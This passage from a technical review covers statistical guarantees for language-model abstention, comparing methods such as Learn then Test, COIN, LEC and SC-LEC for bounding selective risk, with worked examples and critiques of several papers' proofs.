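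A bound on the per-question error rate is easier to meet than the same bound on selective risk, the error rate among released answers. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, releases 100 answers and gets 40 of those wrong. Its selective risk is 40%, but only 4% of the questions got a wrong answer, so it meets a 5% per-question bound. In general, the per-question error rate is coverage multiplied by selective risk, so a 5% bound allows a selective risk of 6.25% at 80% coverage and 50% at 10% coverage.

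Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, control this per-question rate. Their method samples several answers from the model, asks the model how many of them agree, and abstains when too few do. It uses the most generous cut-off for which

(wrong released answers in the sample + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target,

where n is the number of labelled questions. With 999 questions and a 5% target, the sample can contain up to 49 wrong released answers. The correction is small because raising the cut-off can only remove wrong released answers and never adds any, which makes the proof simple.

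This bound holds on average over samples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues turn it into a high-probability bound by splitting the sample into parts, finding a cut-off on each, and using the strictest. For 95% confidence this takes three parts, and the resulting bound is about 2.7 times the original target. They also consider methods that produce high-probability bounds directly, and these bounds are tighter.

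A per-question bound suits an operator who cares about the number of complaints per thousand questions. Users who want to know how far to trust the answers they see need a bound on selective risk. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument, on the grounds that users can already see whether the system answered.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose a cut-off fixed in advance releases 100 answers from the certification sample, and all are right. If the true selective risk is b, the probability of this is (1 − b)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of b at which that probability falls to 5%:

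b = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%.

If the true risk were higher than the bound b, the chance of seeing no errors in the sample would be less than 5%. When the sample contains errors, b is the risk at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer is 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The calculation changes if the operator picks the cut-off from 20 candidates after seeing the labels, because any of the 20 might look safe by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% chance of being wrong equally among them, leaving 0.25% for each. The bound for 100 released answers without an error is then

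b = 1 − 0.0025^(1/100) = 5.8%.

| Released answers | Errors | Bound for one fixed cut-off | Bound when choosing from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| 500 | 10 | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Choosing from 20 candidates nearly doubles the bound in the top row but raises it by only about a third in the bottom row, so the choice affects the bound less when the sample is larger.

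A 5% error target requires at least 59 released answers without an error, or 117 when choosing from 20 candidates. Only released answers count towards these totals, so 20% coverage means labelling about 300 answers in the first case and 600 in the second.

Most selection functions will make some errors, which raises the number of released answers needed. If the true selective risk is 3% and the target is 5%, one fixed cut-off needs roughly 650 released answers to have an 80% chance of passing. With 20 candidate cut-offs, each needs about 1,400 for the same chance.

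### Choosing from many cut-offs

In their 2017 paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv used binary search to reduce the number of cut-offs tested. Their procedure sorts the certification answers by confidence. At each step, it computes the exact binomial bound at the middle of the remaining range, then moves to a lower cut-off if the bound is below the target and to a higher one if not. With 5,000 answers this takes 13 steps, so the procedure divides the error allowance by 13 instead of 5,000.

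They set the confidence level at 99.9%. On ImageNet, they report a guaranteed error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting a prediction as right if the true class is among the network's top five. On CIFAR-10, a 1% target gave 78.6% coverage and a 0.92% error rate on test images, with a reported upper bound of 0.99%.

The CIFAR-10 bound looks too low. The reported rates imply about 31 errors among 3,911 released answers in the certification sample. With the 0.1% allowance divided by 13, the exact formula gives a bound of 1.5%, which is above the target. The proof also assumes that every cut-off in the search is fixed in advance, although each one after the first depends on labels the search has already used. The error rate on test images was below the target in all six CIFAR-10 experiments, but these figures do not support 99.9% confidence.

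Learn then Test avoids the problem in the proof by fixing the list of candidate cut-offs before looking at the certification labels. For each candidate, it calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the selective risk were exactly at the target. A candidate passes if its p-value is small enough. The operator can either divide the 5% allowance among the candidates, as above, or test them in a fixed order from strict to generous, using the full 5% for each and stopping at the first failure.

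Here is an invented example with a 10% target:

| Cut-off | Released answers | Errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (strictest) | 50 | 0 | 0.5% |
| B | 100 | 3 | 0.8% |
| C | 200 | 11 | 1.7% |
| D | 300 | 24 | 14% |
| E (most generous) | 400 | 28 | 2.4% |

Dividing the allowance leaves 1% for each candidate, so only A and B pass, and the operator uses B. With testing in order, A, B and C pass and the test stops at D, so the operator can use C and release twice as many answers as with B. E has a p-value below 5%, but the test never reaches it.

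Testing in order does not require dividing the allowance, because an unsafe cut-off can pass only if the first unsafe one on the list passes. The true risks, not the sample, determine which cut-off that is, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The operator still has to choose a sensible cut-off to start from. If the first cut-off released only 20 answers, the search would end immediately even if all 20 were correct, because the p-value would be 12%. In a test on ImageNet with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out cut-offs that released answers for fewer than 25 of their 5,000 certification images.

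### COIN

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply the exact binomial bound to language models. They choose the most generous cut-off for which the bound is within the target at that cut-off and at every stricter one. They argue that this method needs no correction for the number of cut-offs, partly because selective risk usually rises as the cut-off becomes more generous.

If the starting cut-off is fixed in advance, COIN's rule is equivalent to testing cut-offs in order, and it is valid even if the risk rises and falls as the cut-off loosens. Taken literally, though, the rule would never release any answers, because it requires every stricter cut-off to pass too, and a cut-off that releases only a few answers cannot pass. At a 15% target and 95% confidence, a cut-off needs at least 19 released answers to pass, even if none are wrong. An operator who instead picks the loosest cut-off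 that passes, regardless of the stricter ones, does need the correction for testing multiple cut-offs.

COIN was tested on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, with half of the data used for certification. With Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target, the average selective risk was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. When only a tenth of the data was used for certification, the averages were 13.1% and 10.2%. On CommonsenseQA at the same target, COIN released 85% of the model's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares each new answer with the whole certification sample.

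These risks are averages over 100 random splits of the data, so they do not show how often the risk exceeded the target. COIN's results for the share of right answers released give some indication, because a split scores zero if its test error exceeds the target. With the model Vicuna-13B and a 25% target, the average score was 79% with the exact bound and 92% with a looser bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. A looser bound cannot release more right answers, so the test error must have exceeded the target in at least 13 of the 100 splits with the exact bound. The test error also varies by chance, so this is not evidence that the guarantee failed. When the certification and test sets are the same size, even a valid 95% bound can lead to about 12% of splits exceeding the target.

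### When a generous cut-off only looks safe

Raising the cut-off can increase selective risk, as it did in the ten-question example with the wrong answer "Sydney". The risk can therefore cross the target several times as the cut-off moves.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, rewrite the problem to avoid dividing by the number of released answers. Let error be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let released be 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if not. As long as the system releases some answers, selective risk is within the target exactly when

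E[(error − target) × released] ≤ 0,

where E is the average over questions. With a 20% target, each right released answer contributes −0.2, each wrong one contributes +0.8, and each abstention contributes nothing, so four right answers make up for one wrong one.

The LEC rule adds up these contributions over the certification sample and picks the loosest cut-off at which the total is −1 or less. The margin of 1 allows for the new question, whose answer might be wrong. The rule is much less strict than the exact binomial bound. At a 5% target, 20 released answers without an error are enough for LEC, compared with 59 for the binomial bound at 95% confidence. LEC is designed to give only an average guarantee, which justifies some of the difference.

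But the usual proof of an average guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the cut-off becomes stricter, and LEC's loss can rise. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) had already shown that, without this condition, the average loss can exceed the target by almost any amount. With selective risk, the loosest cut-off that looks safe is often one where the sample happened to contain too few errors.

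Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, disprove the LEC guarantee with an example. Zhiyuan Wang is the first author of this paper as well as of the LEC and COIN papers. In the example, correctness depends on where an answer comes in the confidence ranking:

| Position in the ranking | Answers |
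|---|---|
| Top 10% | All right |
| Next 10% | All wrong |
| Next 40% | All right |
| Bottom 40% | All wrong |

With a 20% target, the operator can safely release up to 12.5% of the answers, or between 50% and 62.5%, but not between 12.5% and 50%. Given a certification sample of 25 answers, the LEC rule releases nothing in 54% of cases. Over all cases, its coverage is 26.0% and its selective risk is 20.8%. These figures come from an exact calculation over the 3,276 ways to divide 25 answers among the four groups, so simulation noise cannot explain why the risk exceeds the target.

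The excess is only 0.8 percentage points, but it disproves the theorem. Taken literally, LEC's formula also sets the cut-off at the score of the next answer in the ranking, so it releases that answer too, which makes the selective risk 25.0%.

On real questions, LEC's measured selective risk was above the target in 21 of 60 combinations of model, question set and target. In four of the 21, all on TriviaQA, the whole uncertainty interval was above the target, though these intervals reflect only the variation from randomly splitting the data.

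### Two partial repairs

One repair, used in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026), is to also require the total to be acceptable at every stricter cut-off. This rules out isolated cut-offs that look safe by luck. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of a very large sample. The condition can also be very strict in a small sample. If the most confident answer in the sample is wrong, and one candidate cut-off releases only that answer, then that cut-off fails and so does every looser one.

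Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adds a penalty for instability. Let K be the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking when the operator leaves out any one labelled answer. The penalty is

2 × max(target, 1 − target) × (average K)/(n + 1).

With 999 labelled answers, a 5% target and an average K of 5, this is about 1 percentage point. A score that ranks answers well should keep K small, because the error rate then crosses the target only once.

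The paper adds this penalty directly to the target. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that a bound on the loss must be divided by coverage to give a bound on selective risk. At 20% coverage, the penalty of 1 point becomes nearly 5. The average value of K is also unknown, and estimating it by resampling the data does not give a proven bound.

### A safe anchor and a reserve

Wang, Ye and colleagues' own repair, SC-LEC, starts from a cut-off that is comfortably safe and allows only a limited move towards a more generous one. It uses three separate sets of data. Scores from the first provide 20 candidate cut-offs. Labels from the second give each candidate a proved lower bound on its reserve, which is

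coverage × (target − selective risk).

The candidate with the largest proved reserve becomes the anchor. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% target, the anchor released 67.3% of answers with a selective risk of 5.4%, a reserve of about 0.098. After allowing for chance, the proved reserve was about 0.082.

The third set decides how far to go beyond the anchor. The operator may add up to h of its n answers, in order of confidence. The probability that a new answer falls in this extra range is at most h/(n + 1), and in the worst case all such answers are wrong. The reserve covers this worst case if

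(1 − target) × h/(n + 1) ≤ reserve,

leaving aside a small correction for the chance that the anchor looks unsafe on the third set. In one run n was 2,738 and the proved reserve was 0.0806, so h was 275. Within that range, SC-LEC takes the most generous cut-off at which the running total is zero or less.

This added 10.3 released answers per 100 questions, of which 2.4 were wrong. The error rate among the added answers was 23.4%, which is above the target. The reserve covered the excess, and the overall selective risk was 7.8%.

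The next table compares coverage and selective risk at a 20% target, averaged or pooled over 100 random splits. SC-LEC and Learn then Test used the same number of labels.

| Questions | Model | Anchor alone | SC-LEC | Learn then Test | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 67.3%, risk 5.4% | 77.5%, risk 7.8% | 99.9%, risk 16.0% | 100.0%, risk 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-32B | 93.3%, risk 2.6% | 99.9%, risk 4.7% | 99.6%, risk 4.6% | 99.9%, risk 4.7% |
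| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 37.2%, risk 9.9% | 39.0%, risk 10.4% | 57.7%, risk 16.9% | 63.8%, risk 20.2% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4%, risk 12.2% | 0.4%, risk 12.2% | 27.9%, risk 15.6% | 34.7%, risk 19.9% |

SC-LEC does well on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but withholds many more answers than necessary on the other two datasets. On CommonsenseQA the model is wrong only 16% of the time, so an operator with a 20% error target could release every answer, but SC-LEC withheld more than a fifth of them.

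On TriviaQA the reserves were too small to allow much expansion. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the typical proved reserve was 0.016 and h was 45. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SC-LEC found a safe anchor in only 2 of the 100 splits and released nothing in the other 98. A likely reason is that the models got far more TriviaQA questions wrong, which left fewer answers in the region with a low error rate. Poor ranking does not explain these results, since the AUCs were similar to those on CommonsenseQA. A second version of SC-LEC, with a stricter limit based on the stability of the cut-off, released nothing on TriviaQA at this target for any of the four models.

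Some of the caution comes from the choice of anchor. When Wang, Ye and colleagues used the most generous candidate with a proved reserve as the anchor, instead of the one with the largest reserve, SC-LEC's coverage with the 32-billion-parameter model rose to almost 100% on CommonsenseQA and to 53.2% on TriviaQA.

Learn then Test nevertheless released more answers than the main version of SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 combinations, the same number in three and fewer in six. It also gives a high-probability guarantee for the cut-off the operator will use, whereas SC-LEC's guarantee is an average over the third data set, with 95% confidence that the reserve is real. Learn then Test is therefore the better default for a single deployment, as Wang, Ye and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their paper is most useful as a warning against rules that pick the most permissive cut-off without a correction.

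### Signs of an invalid guarantee

A correct formula proves nothing if the data or the system do not meet its assumptions. These are the most common warning signs:

- The team used the certification labels earlier, for instance to choose signals or compare versions of the selection function.
- The team drew a new sample whenever the old one failed. An unsafe cut-off with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Adding labels until the cut-off passes causes a similar problem, unless the test was designed for repeated looks.
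- The candidate cut-offs came from the certification sample itself, while the proof assumes a list fixed in advance.
- The questions depend on each other. Suppose the sample has 100 questions in five paraphrases each, and all 500 released answers are right. The formula gives a bound of 0.6%, but if the model always treats paraphrases alike, there are only 100 independent results and the correct bound is 2.95%.
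- The model, prompt, document index or selection function has changed since certification.
- The sample came from a benchmark or an earlier period, while users now ask different questions.
- The labels miss errors. If a judge accepts one in five of the wrong answers that the system releases, a 4% bound on the errors it finds allows a true selective risk of 5%.
- The stated error rate includes abstentions in its denominator, which makes it a per-question bound.

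## Guarantees when several parts of the selection function are learned

A certification sample gives a tight bound when designers use its labels only to set one cut-off. They often want to use the same labels for more choices, such as setting a cut-off on each of two scores, choosing which score to use, or weighting several scores. Each extra choice makes it more likely that an unsafe rule will look safe by chance, so the bound has to account for every rule that the labels could have led them to choose.

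Suppose an operator sets one cut-off on answer probability and another on agreement, with 20 possible positions for each. That makes 400 pairs. Dividing the 5% chance of being wrong equally among them leaves 0.0125% for each. If the chosen pair releases 100 answers from the sample without an error, the upper bound on selective risk is

b = 1 − 0.000125^(1/100) = 8.6%.

With the same 100 answers, the upper bound on the error rate was 2.95% for one fixed cut-off and 5.8% for a choice among 20. To certify an error rate of at most 5%, the operator now needs 176 released answers with no errors.

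The bound grows slowly with the size of the grid. If none of the n released answers is wrong, the bound for M rules is roughly ln(M/0.05)/n, so each extra cut-off with 20 positions adds ln 20, or about 3, to the numerator. Five such cut-offs make 3.2 million combinations, which gives a bound of 16.4% with 100 released answers and 1.8% with 1,000.

Equal division also wastes some of the allowance, because neighbouring pairs release almost the same answers, yet each takes its own share as if its risk of error were separate. Testing in a fixed order avoids this on a grid too. The operator draws a path through the grid from strict pairs to generous ones before looking at the certification labels, then tests each pair along it at the full 5% until one fails. The drawback is that pairs off the path can never be chosen.

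### Large classes of rules and fresh samples

A weighted sum has infinitely many possible weights, so an operator cannot divide the allowance among them. But on a finite set of questions, many different weights release the same answers, so a bound can count the distinct selections instead. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules in a class can split into released and withheld in every possible way. The VC dimension of a weighted sum of five signals with a cut-off is six.

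These bounds hold for every rule in the class at once, which makes them loose. Suppose the best weighted sum of five signals releases no wrong answers among 1,000 labelled questions. A textbook VC bound limits wrong released answers to about 12% of all questions. At 50% coverage, that allows a selective risk of about 25%. If the weights and cut-off had been fixed without using those labels, the binomial bound on selective risk would be 0.6%.

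The alternative is to choose the rule on one part of the labels and certify it on another. With 200 released answers and no errors, using all of them to choose among 400 pairs gives a bound of 4.4%. Using 100 to choose a pair and the other 100 to certify it gives 2.95%. At 95% confidence and with no errors, the two methods give the same bound for 20 candidates, and splitting the answers in half gives a tighter bound for any larger number. Splitting can also give a tighter bound when there are errors. If 10 of 500 released answers are wrong, the bound for 400 pairs is 5.4%, while certifying one pair on half the sample, with 5 errors in 250, gives 4.2%.

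When the labels are split, the operator may choose a worse pair because only half of them inform the choice. If that pair then fails on the second half, the operator has no other pair to fall back on. A safer approach is to use the first half to choose a sequence of pairs and the second half to test them in order.

Setting the cut-off on fresh data does not protect against a mistake in the cut-off formula. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a rule for deciding whether a robot should carry out a proposed action. The rule uses a risk predictor trained on one part of the data and a cut-off set on another. The stated guarantee is an average over many possible training sets, although a robot runs with one trained predictor. The cut-off formula also limits unsafe actions only as a share of all decisions, as a per-question bound does, while the theorem states the same limit as a share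 of the actions carried out.

### Neuro-selection functions

Lee and colleagues divide the allowance among many rules for a language model. They define a neuro-selection function, which releases an answer only if it passes several linear conditions:

s = 1 if (WΦ)ᵢ + bᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and 0 otherwise.

Φ is a list of features, each row of W holds the weights for one condition, and b holds the cut-offs with their signs reversed. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 and an agreement score of 0.6. It passes the condition "probability − 0.5 ≥ 0" but fails "agreement − 0.7 ≥ 0", so a function that requires both conditions withholds it. A function whose only condition is "0.5 × probability + 0.5 × agreement − 0.65 ≥ 0" releases it, because the left side equals 0.05.

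Each condition draws a straight boundary, so a function of the two raw scores could not release the best region in the earlier grid with the weak middle.

In practice, Lee and colleagues learned only b. They fixed W so that each condition used one score, and left learning the weights and features to future work. Their algorithm therefore compares three rules: a threshold on answer probability, a threshold on agreement, and a requirement to meet both. They measure agreement by sampling several answers, using an entailment model to estimate how likely each is not to contradict the original answer, and averaging the estimates.

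The algorithm finds each cut-off by binary search. With the roughly 12,800 examples in the main GPT-3.5 experiment, this takes 14 steps for one cut-off and 14 × 14 = 196 for a pair. The algorithm also splits the allowance equally among the three types of rule, so at 98% confidence each pair gets 2%/(3 × 196), or 0.0034%.

### Pseudo-labels with a bounded error

Human labels are expensive, so the method adds cheaper ones. Lee and colleagues hand-labeled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5 and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The questions came from Natural Questions, the dataset from which NQ-Open was built. They counted an answer as right if it entailed the reference answer. Their exact-matching baseline rejected "Tom Felton" as the actor who plays Draco Malfoy because the reference answer was "Thomas Andrew Felton".

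For each model, another 10,000 questions had reference answers but no human verdict. For these, an entailment model estimated the probability that the answer contradicted the reference, and the algorithm marked the answer right if that probability was low enough. These marks are pseudo-labels. Some are mistaken, but the true selective risk follows from an identity:

selective risk = (wrong but marked right) − (right but marked wrong) + (marked wrong),

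with each term a share of the released answers. Suppose the entailment model marks 20% of released answers wrong, including 6% that are actually right, and misses another 3% that are wrong. The selective risk is 3 − 6 + 20 = 17%.

The algorithm bounds each term separately. It uses the human labels to choose a cut-off for the entailment model that keeps the first term below a limit, and to find a lower bound on the second term. The third term needs no human labels, so the 10,000 extra questions give a precise upper bound. If the bounds in the example were 4%, 5% and 21%, the combined bound would be 20%. The algorithm divides the allowance among five limits for the first term, tries each one, and keeps the one with the lowest combined bound.

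The algorithm then averages this pseudo-label bound with an ordinary binomial bound from the human labels, weighting each by its share of the examples. For GPT-3.5, the weights were about 78% for the pseudo-label bound and 22% for the human-label bound. But both are upper bounds on the same selective risk, and the allowance already covers a failure of either, so the algorithm could use the smaller one, which is never larger than the average.

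The proof also has two gaps, so as written it does not establish exactly 98% confidence. It treats the cut-offs in the binary search as fixed in advance, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof did. It also uses the same human labels both to choose the entailment model's cut-off and to bound how many right answers that cut-off rejects. The practical effect may be small, since the 98th percentile of the test risk over 100 random splits of the GPT-3.5 data was below the 25% target.

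### When no rule meets the target

The algorithm returns a selection function and a number Û, and the theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that selective risk is at most Û. If some rule meets the operator's target, Û is no higher than that target. If none does, the algorithm returns the rule with the lowest bound it found, so the theorem does not guarantee that selective risk will be below the target.

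Suppose the target is 5% and the lowest bound is 12%. The returned function still releases answers, with a guarantee of 12%. Under Learn then Test, no cut-off would pass and the operator would release nothing. Lee and colleagues call their method "controllable" to mark this difference. Anyone who deploys their method needs an additional rule to abstain on everything, or to collect more labels, whenever Û is above the target.

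### What the experiments gained

The table gives coverage and test risk for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The first three rows use pseudo-labels and three quarters of the human labels available for certification. The last row uses all of those human labels and no pseudo-labels.

| Selection function | Natural Questions, 25% target | SQuAD, 15% target |
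|---|---|---|
| Threshold on answer probability | 28.3%, risk 6.1%, target not certified | 86.1%, risk 9.6% |
| Threshold on agreement | 77.7%, risk 17.9% | 21.6%, risk 1.7% |
| Choice among the three types of rule | 73.3%, risk 15.9% | 85.0%, risk 9.2% |
| Better single threshold, human labels only | 86.0%, risk 22.1% | 89.6%, risk 11.2% |

The full method never released more answers than the better of the two thresholds. Its advantage is that it came close on both datasets, although the better score was agreement on Natural Questions and answer probability on SQuAD. With Alpaca-7B on Natural Questions, the method released 31.7% of answers, compared with 32.0% for agreement alone. An operator who had chosen agreement after that experiment would have released only 21.6% of the SQuAD answers.

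The 28.3% result understates how good a score answer probability is. "Not certified" means that the algorithm could not prove a risk below 25%, even though the risk on test answers was 6.1%. At that coverage, the human labels alone should have given a bound near 10%, so the pseudo-labels probably caused the failure. With all the human labels and no pseudo-labels, a threshold on the same score met the target. Lee and colleagues' reported average for the two scores implies that this threshold released 64.7% of the answers.

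They also compare their 73.3% with a "best achievable" figure of 75.35% for human labels alone, which is the average of the two thresholds' results, 64.7% and 86.0%. The better threshold released almost 13 percentage points more than the full method, but it used a third more human labels.

A simpler procedure would give most of the same protection. The operator certifies a threshold on each score with half the allowance and uses the one that releases more answers. In the example with 10 errors among 500 released answers, halving the allowance raises the bound only from 3.4% to about 3.6%. Lee and colleagues instead choose the rule whose bound is closest to the target, presumably because such a rule tends to release more answers. But the operator can count released answers without labels, and the allowance already covers all the candidates, so choosing the rule that releases the most would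 require no additional allowance.

### Risk levels learned for each question

Some methods learn how much risk to accept. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. To include the right answer at least 90% of the time, conformal prediction uses labelled questions to find a threshold that the right answer's probability usually exceeds, and keeps every option above it.

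CAP converts two risk levels into two cut-offs on the model's uncertainty. The system gives one answer when uncertainty is below the first cut-off, gives a set of answers when it is between the two, and tends to abstain when it is above the second, with some randomness near each cut-off. A small network learns the two risk levels by reinforcement learning. The reward rises with accuracy and falls with larger sets and more abstentions.

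This preprint's training procedure computes the reward on the test set, so the reported results do not measure performance on new questions. The main measure, which Tayebati and colleagues call coverage, is also easy to misread. It counts the questions on which the output includes the right answer, plus those on which the system abstains and so avoids a wrong guess. Suppose a system gives 40 single answers, of which 32 are right, and 20 sets of answers, of which 18 include the right one. It abstains on 40 other questions that it would have got wrong. It scores 90% on this measure, although 20% of its single answers are wrong.

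CAP scored between 90.2% and 96.5% on this measure in all 30 combinations of model and dataset in the main results. With Qwen-7B on a test of document summaries, it scored 90.2%, but its accuracy was 47.8%. The accuracy figure gives partial credit for sets. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies may overfit or distort the conformal guarantee.

In the published version, *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the policy chooses a risk level for each question. This can break the usual guarantee even if each level is valid by itself. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard:

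| Risk level | Right answer included, easy | Right answer included, hard | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 100% | 60% | 80% |

A policy that uses the 5% level on easy questions and the 20% level on hard ones includes the right answer only 80% of the time, rather than the 87.5% expected from the average of the levels it used.

The published paper offers a guarantee, called Policy-Calibrated Coverage, that the learned policy's measured coverage reliably estimates its true expected coverage. If the measured rate is 84%, the true rate is probably close to 84%. The guarantee does not ensure that coverage reaches 90%, apply to each question separately, or bound the selective risk of single answers. To bound that risk, an operator can freeze the whole policy, run it on fresh labelled questions, and apply the binomial bound to the single answers it gives.

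### Bounding the errors of answer sets

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) also combines abstention with answer sets, but it takes the selection function as given and calibrates only two cut-offs. One determines which questions to accept, and the other determines how many options to include in the set for an accepted question. The guarantee limits the average loss among accepted questions, for instance the share of sets that leave out the right answer.

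If the operator sets the first cut-off using only the labelled questions, the new question is no longer interchangeable with them, because they influenced the cut-off and it did not. One version of the method solves this by including the new question's score, which needs no label, in the calculation. The cut-off must then be recomputed for every new question.

A second version computes the cut-off once and allows for uncertainty about coverage. If 72% of 1,999 labelled questions pass the first cut-off, the lower bound on coverage at 95% confidence is about 69%. For a 10% target, up to 137 of the accepted questions may then have sets without the right answer, instead of the 143 that the measured coverage would allow. Xu and colleagues state that this bound holds with high probability for the sample the operator has. Their proof does not support that claim, because it combines a high-probability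 bound on coverage with a loss bound that holds only on average over samples.

The algorithm also uses the calibration labels to search for a first cut-off that makes the sets smaller. The main theorem's risk guarantee does not cover a cut-off chosen this way, because the theorem requires one that is fixed or chosen by treating the labelled and new questions alike. A separate theorem covers only set size, and bounds how far the search's average set size is from the smallest possible. Its error term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of cut-offs, so going from 20 to 400 cut-offs raises the term by about 20%.

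On two image datasets, with a 10% target and 70% coverage, the second version's measured risk was between 9.3% and 9.6%. The method is less useful for a language model that must give one answer or abstain, because it reduces the loss by adding options until the set is likely to include the right one, as in "Canberra or Sydney". A model limited to one answer has to reduce errors by withholding more answers, which does not always lower selective risk.

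### The sample cost of a confidence threshold

All these bounds concern the labels used to choose and certify a rule. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, November 2026) instead studies how many examples are needed to learn the answers themselves. The learner sees n questions with error-free yes-or-no labels and must learn both what to answer and when to abstain. The true rule belongs to a known class.

The scoring follows Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses K = 1/(1 − t) points, so K is 10 when t = 0.9.

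When t is at most 0.5, the option to abstain does not improve the best worst-case score, because a coin toss between yes and no loses K/2 points on average, which is at most 1. When t is above 0.5, the average loss after n examples is π/n up to constant factors, where π measures a pattern in the class of possible rules.

To find π, take a finite set of questions and a reference pattern of answers to them. Then consider rules that differ from the reference on k − 1 questions and rules that differ on k. Connect two rules if the second adds a single difference to the first. If every rule in the first group has at least a connections and every rule in the second has at least b, the structure's value is the smaller of a and tb/(1 − t). π is the largest such value on at most n + 1 questions. It lies between half the VC dimension and the star number, which is the largest number of questions on which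 the class contains a reference pattern and every pattern that differs from it on exactly one question. (Both limits are capped at n + 1.)

How much abstaining helps depends strongly on the class:

| Class of possible rules | Factor by which abstaining reduces the loss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated facts, where one answer reveals nothing about another | Exactly K/2 |
| A cut-off on one number | Proportional to K |
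| The answer equals one of many yes-or-no features | Proportional to log K |
| A cut-off on a weighted sum of two or more numbers | Roughly constant |

The last two rows require large samples, and the third also requires many features relative to K. With unrelated facts at t = 0.9, guessing on an unseen question loses 5 points on average and abstaining loses 1. If instead almost every answer follows a default and an unseen question has a 10% chance of being an exception, giving the default loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, the same as abstaining.

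The table also shows the effect of a stricter t. For a cut-off on one number, the loss stays proportional to 1/n however large K is. For a weighted sum of d numbers, it is proportional to (d + 1)K/n, so raising t from 0.75 to 0.9 requires about 2.5 times as many examples for the same loss. The upper and lower limits in the general theorem differ by a factor of about 43, so the theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows but is too imprecise for deciding how many to collect.

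None of these rates applies directly to a selection function for a fixed model. Jiang's learner can replace a wrong answer with the right one, while a selection function can only withhold it and still loses the point for abstaining. The theorem also assumes that the input determines the right answer. The signals for a language model's answer usually don't settle whether it is correct, so even the best possible selection function lets some wrong answers through.

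The size of a class of rules is probably a poor guide to how much data it needs here, as it is in Jiang's setting. Jiang constructs pairs of classes with the same VC dimension and the same star number whose losses differ by a factor that grows with the smaller of K and the VC dimension. For a fixed model, a designer can instead measure how much data is needed by training the selection function on a quarter, a half and all of the training labels and comparing coverage at the target risk on separate data. If coverage still rises between half and all of the labels, more training labels will probably help.

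## Testing a learned selection function against a threshold

A comparison between a learned selection function and a confidence threshold is fair only if both are tested on the same answers, with the same correctness labels. The threshold also has to be a good one, which means trying several confidence scores, keeping the one that best ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and setting its cut-off on the same held-out data that the learned function gets.

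Equal access to labels is harder to arrange, because a learned function needs some labels for training, while a threshold can use them all for certification. Suppose a team has 2,000 labelled answers and wants to certify a 5% selective risk at 50% coverage, with one fixed cut-off and 95% confidence. If the team uses all 2,000 to certify a threshold, the threshold releases 1,000 answers and passes with up to 38 errors (3.8%). If the team uses half to train a selection function, the function releases only 500 of the remaining answers and passes with up to 16 errors (3.2%). The learned function therefore has to lower the error rate by about 0.6 percentage points to make up for the smaller certification set.

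Finally, the two functions need to be compared at the same coverage or the same selective risk. When Salem and colleagues gave easy, medium and hard questions separate cut-offs, the share of Qwen3-4B trials in which selective risk exceeded a 10% target fell from 11% to zero, but coverage also fell, from 84.9% to 47.8%. When they tightened a single threshold to 47.8% coverage, the worst difficulty group exceeded the target in 1% of trials under either method. They had sorted the questions into difficulty groups by the same confidence score, so the separate cut-offs added no new information.

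Matching coverage is easier than matching risk, because it only requires releasing the same number of top-scoring answers from each method, which takes no labels. Matching risk requires separate labelled data to set the cut-off, and the resulting coverage can be unstable. If selective risk rises only from 4.8% to 5.2% between 50% and 80% coverage, a small measurement error can change the coverage at a 5% risk target by 30 points.

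### What the summary measures hide

Papers often reduce a comparison to one number, such as the AUC (also written AUROC), which measures ranking. Another is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. This is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The two can disagree. Suppose two selection functions rank the same ten answers, five right (R) and five wrong (W):

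| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Order, highest score first | W R R R R R W W W W | R R R W W W R R W W |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AURC | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Selective risk at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 60% coverage | 17% | 50% |

An operator who wants 30% coverage should use B, and one who wants 60% should use A. Choosing by AUC would give A in both cases, and choosing by AURC would give B.

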